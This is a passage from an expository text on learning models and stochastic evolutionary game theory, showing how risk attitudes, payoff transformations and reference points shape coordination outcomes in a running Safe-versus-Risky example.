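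In any single round, this person is risk averse about likely gains and risk seeking about likely losses, the same pattern March found in his simulations. They value a lottery somewhere between its mean and the target. If the mean is above the target, the lottery looks like a likely gain, and they value it at less than its mean. If the mean is below the target, it looks like a likely loss, and they value it at more than its mean.

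Let $\mu^*$ be the highest mean on offer. If the target is below $\mu^*$ and all lotteries are symmetric, the lottery with mean $\mu^*$ reaches the target more than half the time, while any lottery with a mean at or below the target reaches it half the time or less. So the person picks a lottery with a mean above the target, and the average payoff tends to rise. If the target is above $\mu^*$, every lottery pays less than the target on average, so the target tends to fall. DellaVigna and LiCalzi prove that the target converges to $\mu^*$, where the person chooses the lottery with the highest mean, as a risk-neutral person would, even though their attitude towards gains and losses never changes.

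Their theorem assumes that every lottery is symmetric and that its payoffs spread continuously over all possible amounts. In Ann's game, Safe violates the second assumption because its payoff is guaranteed, and Ann can then end up playing it forever. If Bob flips a coin to choose his move, Risky pays 1 or 9 with equal chance, which is symmetric around 5. Suppose Ann starts with a target of 5. Safe can't reach it, so she plays Risky. If Bob plays Safe, her average falls to 3. Safe is certain to reach 3, while Risky reaches it only half the time, so she switches to Safe. From then on her average rises towards 4 but never passes it, so she never switches back.

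DellaVigna and LiCalzi give two counterexamples in which one option is a normal lottery with mean 0 and standard deviation 20 and the other is a lopsided lottery. In one, the lopsided lottery pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 11 with probability 0.1. The person prefers it while the target is at most 1 and switches to the normal lottery when the target rises above 1. Choosing the lopsided lottery pulls the average up towards 2, and choosing the normal lottery pulls it down towards 0, so the person alternates between them forever.

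If the other option instead pays $-1$ with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, its mean is 0.1. The target still converges to 0, and the person settles on the normal lottery. DellaVigna and LiCalzi call this final choice risk averse, but that label seems wrong, because the normal lottery has a lower mean and a much larger spread, and every risk-averse expected-utility maximizer would choose the other option. The example does show that adjusting targets can lead away from risk neutrality, but toward risk seeking rather than risk aversion.

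The way people choose also matters. DellaVigna and LiCalzi contrast their model with one by Börgers and Sarin, in which the learner raises or lowers the probability of the latest choice depending on whether its payoff met the current target. Targets adjust to experience in both models, but in Börgers and Sarin's model choices usually fail to converge to the option with the highest mean payoff.

Beggs (2021), in *Reference Points and Learning*, shows what happens when the learner's estimate of an action is itself the reference point and adjusts unequally to gains and losses. Under mild conditions, the estimate converges to the value at which weighted gains and losses cancel out on average, which Beggs identifies as a generalized certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the learner treats as equal to the gamble. If losses count $k$ times as much as gains, the estimate $V$ of Risky against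 a coin-flipping Bob satisfies

$$9-V=k\,(V-1).$$

With $k=1$ this gives the mean, 5. With $k=2$ it gives 3.67, so Ann prefers Safe once she has tried both actions often enough. Her preference switches at $k=5/3$, where Risky is worth exactly 4 to her.

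## Theorems about games: which outcome a population of learners settles on

The theorems about a single learner assume a fixed environment. Ann's payoffs may be random, but her actions don't change their distribution. Now suppose ten people repeatedly play Safe or Risky against random opponents from the group, and all of them adjust to what the others do. Each player who switches to Risky makes Risky slightly better for the other nine, so the population tends to end up with everyone on the same action. Stochastic evolutionary game theory studies which action that will be. The answer depends on the best-response threshold, and a payoff curve moves that threshold.

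### Best response with rare mistakes

In the standard model, one randomly chosen player reconsiders their action each period. This player sees the share of the population currently playing Risky, treats it as the probability of meeting a Risky opponent, and takes the action with the higher expected payoff. With a small probability $m$, the player takes the other action, by mistake or as an experiment.

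When players weigh payoffs at face value, the threshold share of players on Risky is 3/8. If three or fewer of the ten players are on Risky, everyone who reconsiders picks Safe, and the population moves to all-Safe. If four or more are on Risky, it moves to all-Risky. Either outcome would last forever if players never made mistakes. The population leaves all-Safe when mistakes have put four players on Risky at once, and it leaves all-Risky when mistakes have put seven on Safe. Four mistakes close together are rare and seven are much rarer, so the population spends most of its time at all-Risky.

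The exact ratio is easy to find. Only one player moves at a time, so in the long run the population goes from $i$ Risky players to $i+1$ exactly as often as it goes back. Chaining these balances together from 0 to 10 gives

$$\frac{\text{time at all-Risky}}{\text{time at all-Safe}}=\left(\frac{1-m}{m}\right)^{7-4}.$$

With $m=0.1$ the ratio is 729, and with $m=0.01$ it is about 970,000. The ratio grows without limit as $m$ shrinks, so all-Risky is the stochastically stable outcome, meaning the one the population still occupies in the long run as mistakes become vanishingly rare.

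*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) established the general rule that in a symmetric two-action game with two strict equilibria, ongoing mutations select the risk-dominant one. An action is risk-dominant exactly when its threshold is below one half, so more than half of the population has to err before everyone abandons it.

### Four curves in the running example

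If players apply a payoff transformation $u$ and maximize expected utility, Risky becomes the better choice when its share exceeds

$$\frac{u(4)-u(1)}{u(9)-u(1)}.$$

The table gives this threshold for four transformations, along with the number of mistakes that a population of ten needs to leave each outcome.

| Transformation | Threshold for Risky | Mistakes to leave all-Safe | Mistakes to leave all-Risky | Time at all-Risky ÷ time at all-Safe, $m=0.1$ |
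|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.1875 | 2 | 9 | 4.8 million |
| Money | 0.375 | 4 | 7 | 729 |
| Square root | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Logarithm | 0.63 | 7 | 4 | 1/729 |

The population already favors Risky when payoffs are unweighted, and squaring them strengthens that preference. Taking the square root leaves the population with no long-run preference, and taking the logarithm makes it favor the other outcome. Among power functions $x^r$, the switch happens at $r=\tfrac12$, so a population can be noticeably risk averse, with $r=0.7$ for example, and still spend most of its time at the better outcome.

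These players compare expected utilities, so multiplying $u$ by a positive number or adding a constant to it has no effect. With logarithmic utility, however, adding 10 to every monetary payoff lowers the threshold from 0.63 to 0.44 and changes the long-run outcome from all-Safe to all-Risky, because the logarithm is closer to linear at larger payoffs.

### Which games keep their outcome under every curve

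Nax and Newton (2019), in *Risk attitudes and risk dominance in the long run*, asked when an action stays risk-dominant whatever the curve, provided only that the curve is concave, or only that it is convex. Let one action earn $a$ against itself and $b$ against the other action, and let the other action earn $c$ and $d$ in those same two cases, with $a>c$ and $d>b$ so that players want to match. Under the curve $u$, the first action is risk-dominant if

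$$u(a)+u(b)>u(c)+u(d).$$

Their first proposition states that this holds for every concave $u$ if and only if $a+b>c+d$ and $b\ge c$. The first condition means that the first action is risk dominant in money. The second makes that action maximin, since otherwise $b$ would be the lowest payoff in the game.

Both conditions are necessary. A straight line counts as concave, so the action must be risk-dominant in money. If $b<c$, a curve that is straight down to the second-lowest payoff and much steeper below it lowers only the utility of $b$, and a steep enough drop ends the action's risk dominance. In the running example, Risky's 1 is the lowest payoff and 4 is the next lowest. If each unit below 4 counts $\lambda$ times as much as a unit above it, Risky's two utilities, measured from 4, are $5$ and $-3\lambda$. Risky stops being risk-dominant when $\lambda$ passes 5/3. Beggs's learner, for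 whom losses count $k$ times as much as gains, stops preferring Risky against a coin-flipping opponent at the same value, $k=5/3$.

To see that the conditions are sufficient, suppose first that $a>d$. Since $b$ is at least $c$, the inequality holds term by term for any increasing curve. If $a\le d$, both $a$ and $b$ lie between $c$ and $d$. Against an opponent who plays each action with equal probability, the first action offers a higher mean with less spread, which any player with a concave curve prefers.

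The second proposition is the counterpart for convex curves. The action stays risk-dominant under every convex $u$ if and only if $a+b>c+d$ and $a\ge d$. The second condition means that coordinating on this action gives at least as high a payoff as coordinating on the other. If $d$ were the highest payoff in the game, a sufficiently convex curve could give it enough weight to make the other action risk-dominant. If $a\ge d$, the first action is either better term by term or has a higher mean and more spread, which a player with a convex curve prefers.

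In the running example, Risky satisfies the conditions of the convex proposition but fails the maximin condition of the concave one, which agrees with the table. In the variant where Safe pays 6 and is risk-dominant, Safe is also maximin, so all-Safe remains the outcome under every concave curve. However, Safe isn't payoff-dominant, and a convex curve can change the outcome. Squaring the payoffs gives Risky $81+1=82$ against $36+36=72$ for Safe, and the population moves to all-Risky. This outcome pays everyone more, and the population would not reach it with unweighted payoffs.

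Only an action that is both maximin and payoff-dominant is immune to curves of either kind. Such an action is also risk-dominant if at least one of the inequalities defining those two properties is strict.

The propositions cover every curve of a given shape, however steep, so if a game fails a condition, it follows only that some curve of that shape overturns the result. Nax and Newton suggest using the propositions when a modeler knows that people are risk averse but not by how much. Such a modeler can't rely on risk dominance alone to predict the long-run outcome and has to check the maximin condition too.

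### Loss aversion reinterpreted

The propositions developed from a result about loss aversion. In *Prospect dynamics and loss dominance*, Sawa and Wu (2018) studied a population whose members compare each payoff with a reference point and give losses more weight than gains. They found that risk dominance does not guarantee stochastic stability in such a population. They called an action loss-dominant if it is both risk-dominant and maximin, and proved that the population settles on such an action for any degree of loss aversion and any reference point.

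Nax and Newton argue that loss aversion itself has little to do with the result. The utility function in this theorem is linear on each side of the reference point, with slope 1 above it and slope $\lambda\ge1$ below it. The function is therefore concave wherever the reference point lies, so the proposition about concave curves already covers it.

The result does not change if the reference point moves with the population, for example because people compare their earnings with the current average. A player who reconsiders looks only at which action is better. If the loss-dominant action is risk-dominant under each of the curves, it is the better choice whenever at least half the population plays it, so moving the population away from it always takes more mistakes than moving the population toward it.

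To separate loss aversion from concavity, Nax and Newton use the curved utility function from prospect theory, in which a loss of size $z$ lowers utility by $\lambda z^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha\le1$. When $\alpha<1$, each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before, so the curve is convex over losses. Consider the variant in which Safe pays 6 and is loss-dominant, and set the reference point at 9. Safe is then a certain loss of 3, while Risky against a coin-flipping opponent is an even chance of no loss or a loss of 8. With $\alpha=1$, the expected loss of utility is $3\lambda$ for Safe and $4\lambda$ for Risky, so Safe is better. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, it is $1.73\lambda$ for Safe and $1.41\lambda$ for Risky, so Risky is better. The preference switches at $\alpha\approx0.71$. Making the players more loss averse can't restore the preference for Safe, because $\lambda$ cancels from the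 comparison. If $\alpha$ is close enough to 1, the original theorem still holds.

### The entropic risk measure

A single scale for attitude to risk makes it possible to say how much risk aversion it takes to change the outcome. Mohammadi and colleagues let players value each action by the entropic risk measure $\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E[e^{\beta R}]$, with positive $\beta$ for risk lovers and negative $\beta$ for the risk averse. Setting the values of the two actions equal gives the threshold

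$$x^*_\beta=\frac{v(d)-v(b)}{[v(a)-v(c)]+[v(d)-v(b)]},\qquad\text{where } v(x)=e^{\beta x}.$$

This is the ordinary threshold with an exponential curve applied to the payoffs. When $\beta$ is positive, taking the logarithm and dividing by $\beta$ preserve order, so the action with the higher entropic value also has the higher average of $e^{\beta R}$. When $\beta$ is negative, dividing by $\beta$ reverses the order, so the better action has the higher average of $-e^{\beta R}$. The players therefore rank actions exactly as expected-utility maximizers would with the convex utility $u(x)=e^{\beta x}$ for positive $\beta$ and the concave utility $u(x)=-e^{\beta x}$ for negative $\beta$, so the propositions about convex and concave curves apply to them.

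Under the entropic measure, when one outcome is payoff-dominant and the other is maximin, the threshold for the payoff-dominant action falls steadily from 1 to 0 as $\beta$ rises, so it crosses one half exactly once, at some critical value $\beta^\dagger$. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that, with uniform mistakes and a large enough population, the maximin outcome is stochastically stable below $\beta^\dagger$ and the payoff-dominant outcome above it.

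In the running example the formula simplifies to

$$x^*_\beta=\frac{e^{3\beta}-1}{e^{8\beta}-1},$$

and the critical value is about $-0.13$. A person with this $\beta$ values an even chance of 1 or 9 at exactly 4, one unit below its mean. So a population does not need to be very cautious to end up on Safe. Adding 10 to every payoff would change nothing here, unlike with the logarithm, because the formula contains only differences between payoffs.

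The required population size depends on $\beta$ and may grow without limit near the critical value, where both outcomes need almost the same number of mistakes.

### What logit choice adds

With uniform mistakes, a player is as likely to make a ruinous mistake as a trivial one. Under logit choice, mistakes become less likely the more they cost. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the value of Risky minus the value of Safe when a share $x$ plays Risky, and let the noise level $\eta$ be the inverse of the sensitivity parameter in the logit formula. As $\eta$ shrinks, what matters is the total payoff that players give up on the way out of an outcome, rather than the number of mistakes. In a large population all-Risky is stochastically stable if

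$$\int_0^1\Delta(x)\,dx>0.$$

Mohammadi and colleagues again find that the population settles on the maximin outcome below a critical $\beta$ and on the payoff-dominant outcome above it, but the critical value can differ. In the running example it is about $-0.19$ under logit choice and $-0.13$ under uniform mistakes. At $\beta=-0.15$ the threshold for Risky is 0.52, so uniform mistakes lead to all-Safe while logit choice leads to all-Risky.

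This disagreement comes from the logarithm in the entropic measure. For an expected-utility maximizer with a fixed curve, $\Delta(x)$ is a straight line. The areas above and below zero are then triangles with the same slope, and the positive one is larger exactly when the threshold is below one half. Logit choice and uniform mistakes therefore agree for such players.

With the entropic measure, $\Delta(x)$ is curved, but its endpoints don't depend on $\beta$. When everyone plays Risky there is no uncertainty, so switching to Safe lowers a player's payoff by $9-4=5$. When everyone plays Safe, switching to Risky lowers it by 3. Because $\Delta(x)$ curves between these endpoints, the threshold can be slightly above one half while the positive area is still larger than the negative one.

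An outcome that is both maximin and payoff-dominant is also safe under logit choice, at any $\beta$, if the population is large enough, but this result depends on how players value risk. Sawa and Wu (2018), in *Reference-dependent preferences, super-dominance and stochastic stability*, call such an outcome super-dominant. They show that it is stochastically stable under uniform mistakes for any model of reference-dependent preferences. They also show that in every two-action coordination game with a super-dominant outcome, some model of reference-dependent preferences makes that outcome unstable under logit choice.

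A reference point that moves with the population can do this because it changes the size of payoff differences. Suppose action 1 pays 4 against itself and 1 against action 2, while action 2 pays 0 against action 1 and 2 against itself. Coordinating on action 1 is super-dominant. In plain money, $\Delta(x)=5x-1$, where $x$ is the share on action 1. The area between $\Delta$ and zero that the population must cross is 1.6 to leave the better outcome and only 0.1 to leave the worse one. Now suppose that players near the worse outcome have a reference point of at least 4, so that every payoff is a loss and is weighted by $\lambda$, while players near the better outcome have a reference point of at most 0, so that every payoff is a gain. The area for leaving the worse outcome becomes $0.1\lambda$, and the population settles on that outcome if $\lambda$ exceeds 16. Both the reference point and the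 weight on losses are implausible here, though a less contrived example may exist. The example still shows why the result for the entropic measure, which stays the same in every state of the population, doesn't carry over to all ways of modeling risk.

### More than two actions

With many actions, a population can leave an outcome by many routes, so a single threshold no longer determines which outcome it settles on. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore prove results only for large enough $|\beta|$ and uniform mistakes.

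A coordinated outcome is called strongly payoff-dominant if its payoff exceeds, by some margin $\delta$, every payoff possible from any other action. For every $\beta$ above $\log 2/\delta$, this outcome is uniquely stochastically stable in large populations, because a risk-loving player needs only a modest chance of the best payoff to choose its action. If a share $q$ of the population plays the action, its entropic value is at least its best payoff minus $\log(1/q)/\beta$. When $\beta$ exceeds $\log 2/\delta$, this is still better than any alternative for some $q$ below one half. Fewer than half of the players therefore have to err to move the population to this outcome, while more than half have to err to move it away.

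The condition for the cautious case is that an action's worst payoff exceeds the best payoff any other action can get against it. If the difference is $\delta'$, the population settles on that action for every $\beta$ below $-\log2/\delta'$.

The example game has four actions. Action 2 pays 10 if both players choose it but $-10$ against two of the other actions. Action 4 pays 5 if both choose it and never less than 2. No action other than action 2 pays more than 7, so $\delta=3$, and the population settles on action 2 when $\beta$ exceeds 0.23. No other action earns more than 0 against action 4, so $\delta'=2$, and the population settles on action 4 when $\beta$ is below $-0.35$. The theorem does not determine the outcome for values in between.

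These bounds are loose when there are only two actions. In the running example, they guarantee all-Risky above $\beta=0.14$ and all-Safe below $-0.23$, but the exact switch is at $-0.13$.

### Two populations with different roles

Many coordination problems involve two kinds of players, such as buyers and sellers, who have different payoffs and meet only players of the other kind. Mohammadi and colleagues show that a super-dominant outcome is again stochastically stable whatever the two sides' attitudes to risk, under both uniform mistakes and logit choice. Where no outcome is super-dominant, they can still count the mistakes needed to leave each outcome. The population leaves through whichever side needs fewer mistakes, so each side's risk attitude affects how easily the other side can upset the outcome. The general logit case remains unsolved.

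They also simulated a game in which the two populations prefer different outcomes. The first population earns 7 if both sides choose action 1, 1 if only it chooses action 1, and a sure 4 from action 2. The second population earns 5 when both sides choose action 1 and 6 when both choose action 2. Each population had 100 members, half of them on each action at the start, and each run lasted 1,500 individual revisions. As the first population became more risk loving, more runs ended near its preferred outcome. This shift happened near the values of $\beta$ at which it takes the same number of mistakes to leave either outcome, and where it happened depended on the second population's risk attitude.

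Mistakes can have had little to do with this result, though it looks like support for the theory of rare mistakes. At the noise level $\eta=0.1$, a mistake had probability $e^{-10}$, about 1 in 22,000, and more than nine runs in ten would have contained none. The runs show how a population moves from an even split when players respond almost perfectly. Risk attitude affects this movement because it sets the threshold each side has to cross.

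### Populations that mix cautious and bold players

All these results assume that everyone in a population has the same attitude to risk. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, by Mohammadi and Zhang with Yiman Fong, drops this assumption. Its population consists of two groups with the same payoffs but different values of $\beta$.

In their example, action A pays 4 against A and 0 against B, while action B pays 3 against A and 2 against B. Everyone would rather coordinate on A, but B is risk-dominant. Thirty percent of the players are risk loving, with $\beta=2$, and choose A when its share of the population exceeds 0.0204. The other 70% are risk averse, with $\beta=-0.5$, and choose A only when its share exceeds 0.878. If all the risk-loving players choose A and all the risk-averse players choose B, the share of A is 0.30, which lies between the two thresholds,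 so nobody wants to switch.

The average payoff in this split population is 1.97, compared with 2 if everyone plays B and 4 if everyone plays A. The bold players average only 1.2, since they meet another A player 30% of the time and get nothing otherwise. They keep playing A because their gamble is worth 3.4 under the entropic measure. The cautious players average 2.3, more than the 2 they would earn if everyone played B.

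The split is also very durable. With 100 players and uniform mistakes, these are the numbers of mistakes needed to move between outcomes:

| From | To | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| All on B | Split | 3 |
| Split | All on B | 28 |
| All on A | Split | 13 |
| Split | All on A | 58 |

The split is therefore uniquely stochastically stable. The general condition comes from the same comparison. Let $p$ be the share of bold players, and let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be the thresholds of the bold and the cautious. In a large population, moving from all-B to the split takes a share $\tau_1$ of mistaken players, and moving back takes $p-\tau_1$. Moving from all-A to the split takes $1-\tau_2$, and moving back takes $\tau_2-p$. The split is the harder one to leave in both comparisons when

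$$2\tau_1<p<2\tau_2-1.$$

Some $p$ satisfies this only if the two thresholds are more than one half apart, so a small difference in attitude is not enough.

The running example shows how demanding this is. Suppose that some players use squared payoffs and the rest use logarithms. Their thresholds, 0.1875 and 0.63, differ by 0.44, so no mixture of the two types produces a lasting split in a large population. A population of only logarithmic players spends most of its time at all-Safe. Once more than 26% of players use squared payoffs, all-Risky becomes the stable outcome, even if logarithmic players are still the majority.

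### Limits on changing attitudes

If attitudes to risk determine the outcome, someone who can change them might steer a population to the better one. In the intended application of the mixed-population model, the players are autonomous agents that a designer can train. In the example, everyone starts with $\beta=0$, which makes the threshold for A 2/3, and the population settles on B. The designer raises $\beta$ to 2 for some of the players.

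In a large population, converting less than about 4% of the players changes nothing. Converting between 4% and a third produces the split, which lowers the average payoff below the 2 that everyone earned before the designer intervened. The whole population moves to A and earns 4 only if the designer converts more than a third. With 100 players, the designer must convert 34. Adding new risk-loving players instead takes at least 51, because the original 100 remain and the newcomers must make up more than a third of the larger group.

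Making the converted players bolder doesn't reduce the share of players who must be converted, because the cautious players switch to A only when it is common enough, and a small minority of A players can't make it that common. The converted players' own threshold must also fall below one half, which in this game requires $\beta$ above about 0.28 even if the designer converts almost everybody.

### How far the assumptions stretch

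Every player in these models knows the payoff table and the exact share of the population on each action. Real players might see only a few others. Suppose that each player who reconsiders looks at three others and treats the proportions among them as the probabilities. Players with the thresholds for plain money (0.375), the square root (0.5) and the logarithm (0.63) then all behave the same way, choosing Risky if at least two of the three do, and the population has no built-in tendency towards either outcome. Only the squared curve, with its threshold of 0.1875, makes a player choose Risky after seeing one Risky player in three.

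With a sample of two, curvature matters more than it did under full information. Players who value money linearly choose Risky if at least one of the two players they sample does. When the share on Risky is $x$, this happens with probability $1-(1-x)^2$, which is larger than $x$ for $0<x<1$, so Risky spreads from a small minority without further mistakes. Logarithmic players choose Risky only if both sampled players do, which has probability $x^2$, so Risky steadily dies out. Whether a given curve affects the outcome therefore depends on what players can observe. Sawa and Wu (2023), in *Statistical inference in evolutionary dynamics*, prove that the behavior of players with diverse preferences who rely on statistical inference converges to a set of sampling equilibria. Learners who see only their own payoffs, like those of Sarin and Vahid, have even less information.

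The assumption that all mistakes are equally likely is more delicate. In 1996 Bergin and Lipman showed that different rules for mistakes can produce different long-run outcomes, as the ten-player population illustrates. With plain money, it takes four mistakes to leave all-Safe and seven to leave all-Risky. Suppose that people wrongly play Safe with probability $m$ but wrongly play Risky only with probability $m^2$, because a lone Risky player does so badly. Leaving all-Safe is then about as unlikely as eight ordinary mistakes, compared with seven for leaving all-Risky, so all-Safe becomes the stable outcome even without a curve in the model.

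Nax and Newton note that risk dominance remains the relevant criterion for a large family of rules in which the chance of a mistake depends only on the payoff it loses. They also cite models in which it does not. If players sometimes imitate others, or if those who earn more switch less often, payoff dominance and maximin affect the outcome even for risk-neutral players. So a population settling on the maximin outcome doesn't show that its members have a concave curve. Experimenters have begun to measure the mistakes people make, which is the natural way to choose between these rules.

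In the ten-player population with plain money and $m=0.1$, it takes about 340 revisions on average, or 34 per player, before four players are on Risky at the same time. This is already more than the ten rounds that Roth and Erev's subjects played. With $m=0.01$ it takes about 1.3 million revisions. With $m=0.1$ and twenty players, it takes about 10,000, or 500 per player. The theorems are cleanest for tiny $m$ and large populations, where the wait is impractically long. The analysis of mixed populations doesn't guarantee speed either.

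Nax and Newton cite two findings on how quickly players converge to the risk-dominant action. Norman found that convergence can speed up if players are slow to react to small payoff differences. Newton and Angus found that groups of players who switch together can greatly speed it up or slow it down.

Over a few dozen rounds, the starting point matters more than rare mistakes, and the same threshold determines where the population goes from there. If five of the ten players begin on Risky, a population that values plain money is above its threshold of 0.375 and drifts to all-Risky within a few revisions per player. A logarithmic population is below its threshold of 0.63 and drifts to all-Safe. If only two players begin on Risky, only the population with the squared curve, whose threshold is 0.1875, drifts to all-Risky.

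## Simulations of the path to coordination

The theorems about populations describe play over a very long run, but when two people meet for only a few dozen rounds, their first few rounds largely determine what they go on to learn. A modeler can study these short encounters by fixing a learning rule and a payoff curve, simulating the game thousands of times and counting how many pairs reach each outcome. The opening rounds are simple enough to work out by hand.

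### Ann and Bob, round by round

Suppose Ann and Bob both use the reinforcement rule and start with an attraction of 5 for each action, for the total of 10 that Roth and Erev chose. A raw power function also changes the speed of learning, so the curves here leave a payoff of 4 unchanged, with $u(x)=x^2/4$ for the risk-loving learner and $u(x)=2\sqrt{x}$ for the risk-averse one.

| Learner | 9 becomes | 4 becomes | 1 becomes | Average for Risky against a coin-flipping opponent |
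|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 20.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 10.25 |
| Money | 9 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Square root | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

In the first round each player chooses Risky with probability one half. The next table gives the probability that Ann plays Risky in the second round.

| First round | Squares | Money | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play Risky | 83% | 74% | 69% |
| Ann plays Risky, Bob plays Safe | 51% | 55% | 58% |
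| Ann plays Safe | 36% | 36% | 36% |

Early luck helps the risk-loving pair most. If both players happen to choose Risky in the first round, the chance that both repeat it is 70% when they weigh payoffs by their squares, 54% when they use the money amounts and 47% when they use square roots.

The row for the failed attempt shows the opposite pattern. After a failure, the risk-averse learner is more inclined to play Risky than the risk-loving learner is. Even a disappointing payoff reinforces the action that earned it, and the square root raises that payoff from 1 to 2. In expected-utility theory, concavity makes a bad outcome hurt more because the gap between 1 and 4 matters, but the reinforcement rule responds to the size of the payoff itself.

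Averaged over all possible first-round outcomes, Ann's probability of playing Risky moves from 50% to 51.5% if she learns from squared payoffs, 49.9% if she learns from money payoffs, and 49.6% if she learns from their square roots. The money learner drifts very slightly away from Risky, although Risky pays 5 on average and Safe pays 4. This is the dilution effect that makes the reinforcement rule inherently cautious. If the starting total were 100, the money learner would drift towards Risky.

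The pair can still become better coordinated while neither player's average probability moves much, because their shared history makes their choices more alike. Their chance of matching is 50% in the first round. In the second it rises to 56% with squares, 53% with money and 52% with square roots, and with squares most of the gain comes from matching on Risky.

### Lock-in, and how a pair gets out of it

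Suppose both players happen to choose Safe five times in a row. All three learners then have attractions of 25 for Safe and 5 for Risky, so each plays Risky with probability 1/6. If Ann now tries Risky, the round can go badly or well for her.

| What happens in round six | Squares | Money | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann tries Risky alone: her next probability of Risky | 17% | 19% | 22% |
| Both try Risky: each player's next probability of Risky | 50% | 36% | 31% |
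| Probability above which Risky pays more on average | 19% | 37.5% | 50% |

A single lucky coincidence reverses the effect of five rounds of Safe for the risk-loving pair. Both players end up far above the threshold, and further play will tend to carry them to Risky. The money pair ends up just under its threshold and the square-root pair well under, so both pairs will tend to return to Safe. After five rounds of Safe, the coincidence has only a 1 in 36 chance of happening in the next round, and after fifty rounds the chance is 1 in 1,764.

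How fast do the experiments with Risky die out? Near the outcome where both play Safe, the attraction of Safe after $n$ rounds is about $4n$. Ann plays Risky with probability $A_R/4n$ and earns $u(1)$ when she does, so $A_R$ grows roughly like $n^{u(1)/4}$, and her probability of playing Risky is proportional to

$$n^{\,u(1)/4-1}.$$

The exponent is $-15/16$ with squares, $-3/4$ with money and $-1/2$ with square roots, so ten times as many rounds cut the rate of experiments by a factor of 8.7, 5.6 or 3.2, respectively. Near the better outcome, the same calculation shows that ten times as many rounds cut the rate at which players slip back to Safe by a factor of 6.3, 3.6 or 2.2. The square-root learner is therefore the slowest to settle on either outcome. Under this rule, a concave curve both delays coordination and tilts it towards Safe.

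### Curvature and scale

Those results on speed depend on scaling the squares so that the payoff of 4 stays fixed. With raw squares the payoffs would be 81, 16 and 1, and playing Safe once would raise its probability from 50% to 81%, compared with 64% under the scaled squares. Ann's attitude to risk is the same in both cases. Raw squares with starting attractions of 5 produce the same choices, round by round, as scaled squares with starting attractions of 1.25.

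Another modeler might hold the payoff of 9 fixed. The squares learner would then see payoffs of 9, 1.78 and 0.11, and the square-root learner would see 9, 6 and 3. One round of Safe would raise its probability to 58% for the squares learner and 69% for the square-root learner, so the risk-averse learner would lock in to Safe faster. The claim that convex learners learn faster is therefore meaningful only if the modeler specifies which payoff is fixed. The threshold for Risky is the same under any of these scalings.

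The sensitivity parameter $\lambda$ in logit models creates the same ambiguity. Xie proves that multiplying the utilities and the starting attractions by a constant and dividing $\lambda$ by it leaves every choice probability unchanged. Someone who reacts strongly to one dollar may be very sensitive to payoffs or may value the dollar highly, and no record of choices in a single game can distinguish the two explanations.

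The scale of payoffs can even determine whether players coordinate at all. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017), the outcome depends mainly on the rate at which players forget divided by their sensitivity to payoffs. If this ratio is low, a coordination game has several stable resting points that correspond to its equilibria. If it is high, or if the payoffs differ too little, players settle into mixing their actions, possibly far from any equilibrium.

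The running example shows how a curve can move players from one regime to the other. Take EWA learners who count forgone payoffs in full, with $\rho=0$, and ignore chance variation. If $\Delta(x)$ is the average advantage of Risky when the opponent plays it with probability $x$, a resting point where both players behave alike satisfies

$$x=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\,\Delta(x)\right)}.$$

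With $\phi=\lambda=\tfrac12$ and the scaled payoffs, the squares learners have one resting point, where they play Risky almost always. The money learners have two stable resting points, where they play Risky 10% or 99% of the time, and their starting point determines which they reach. The square-root learners have only one, where they play Risky half the time, so they never coordinate. Doubling $\lambda$ makes them settle on playing Risky either 2% or 98% of the time. An observer could attribute their failure to coordinate at $\lambda=\tfrac12$ to either their caution or their indifference to small stakes, and each explanation would be partly right.

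### Xie's simulation of the same game

Xie simulates the game from the running example. In each run, 100,000 fixed pairs play for 200 periods. Each player begins with a 37% chance of choosing Risky, so about 15% of pairs start on the better outcome. The "true" players have the utility $\sqrt{x}$, which gives 3, 2 and 1. One comparison group has the utility $x$, and the other has $\sqrt{x}+2$, which gives 5, 4 and 3.

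The learning model generalizes EWA. It weights a forgone payoff by $\delta_1$ if that payoff is at least as good as the one received and by $\delta_0$ if it is worse. Old attractions fade at different rates for chosen and unchosen actions. In the benchmark, $\delta_1=0.8$ and $\delta_0=0.5$, and the player carries over 0.9 of the old attraction for the chosen action and 0.7 for the unchosen one. Xie picked these values so that nearly every pair would end on one of the two pure equilibria, and more than 99% do.

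When utility equals money, the share of pairs on the better outcome reaches 50% by about the tenth period and stays there. When utility is the square root of money, pairs learn more slowly and fewer than half reach the better outcome. With the square root plus 2, the share is lower still.

The last result would be impossible in expected-utility theory, where $\sqrt{x}$ and $\sqrt{x}+2$ represent the same preferences. By Xie's Proposition 1, adding a constant to utility leaves a learner's choices unchanged if and only if the learner updates chosen and unchosen actions alike, counting forgone payoffs in full and letting old attractions fade at the same rate for both. Of the rules described earlier, only belief learning meets this condition. When forgone payoffs count for less, a positive constant favors repeating the last choice, just as adding 10 to every payoff did after Ann's disappointing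 round.

The next table shows how much each outcome of a single round raises the attraction of Risky relative to Safe for Ann, using the benchmark weights. It leaves out the fading of old attractions and the division by experience.

| Outcome | Money | Square root | Square root plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play Risky | +7 | +2 | +3 |
| Ann plays Risky, Bob plays Safe | −2.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Ann plays Safe, Bob plays Risky | +3.2 | +0.4 | 0 |
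| Both play Safe | −3.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

Adding 2 makes players learn more from rounds in which they matched and less from rounds in which they did not. If Ann plays Safe while Bob tries Risky, she misses a payoff of 9. With the square root this moves her towards Risky, but with the constant added it has no effect. Since most players begin on Safe, the stronger pull to repeat a choice favors Safe. At Xie's starting probabilities, the average push on Ann is −0.20 with money, −0.37 with the square root and −0.63 with the constant. The simulated pairs miss the better outcome least often with money and most often with the constant.

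Xie's other runs fit this account. When players update both actions alike, the paths for $\sqrt{x}$ and $\sqrt{x}+2$ coincide. When Xie equalizes only the weights on payoffs or only the fading of attractions, adding the constant makes pairs learn faster, and fewer of them end up at the better outcome. Before Xie's paper, experimenters had already tested how people respond to constants added to the payoffs of laboratory games.

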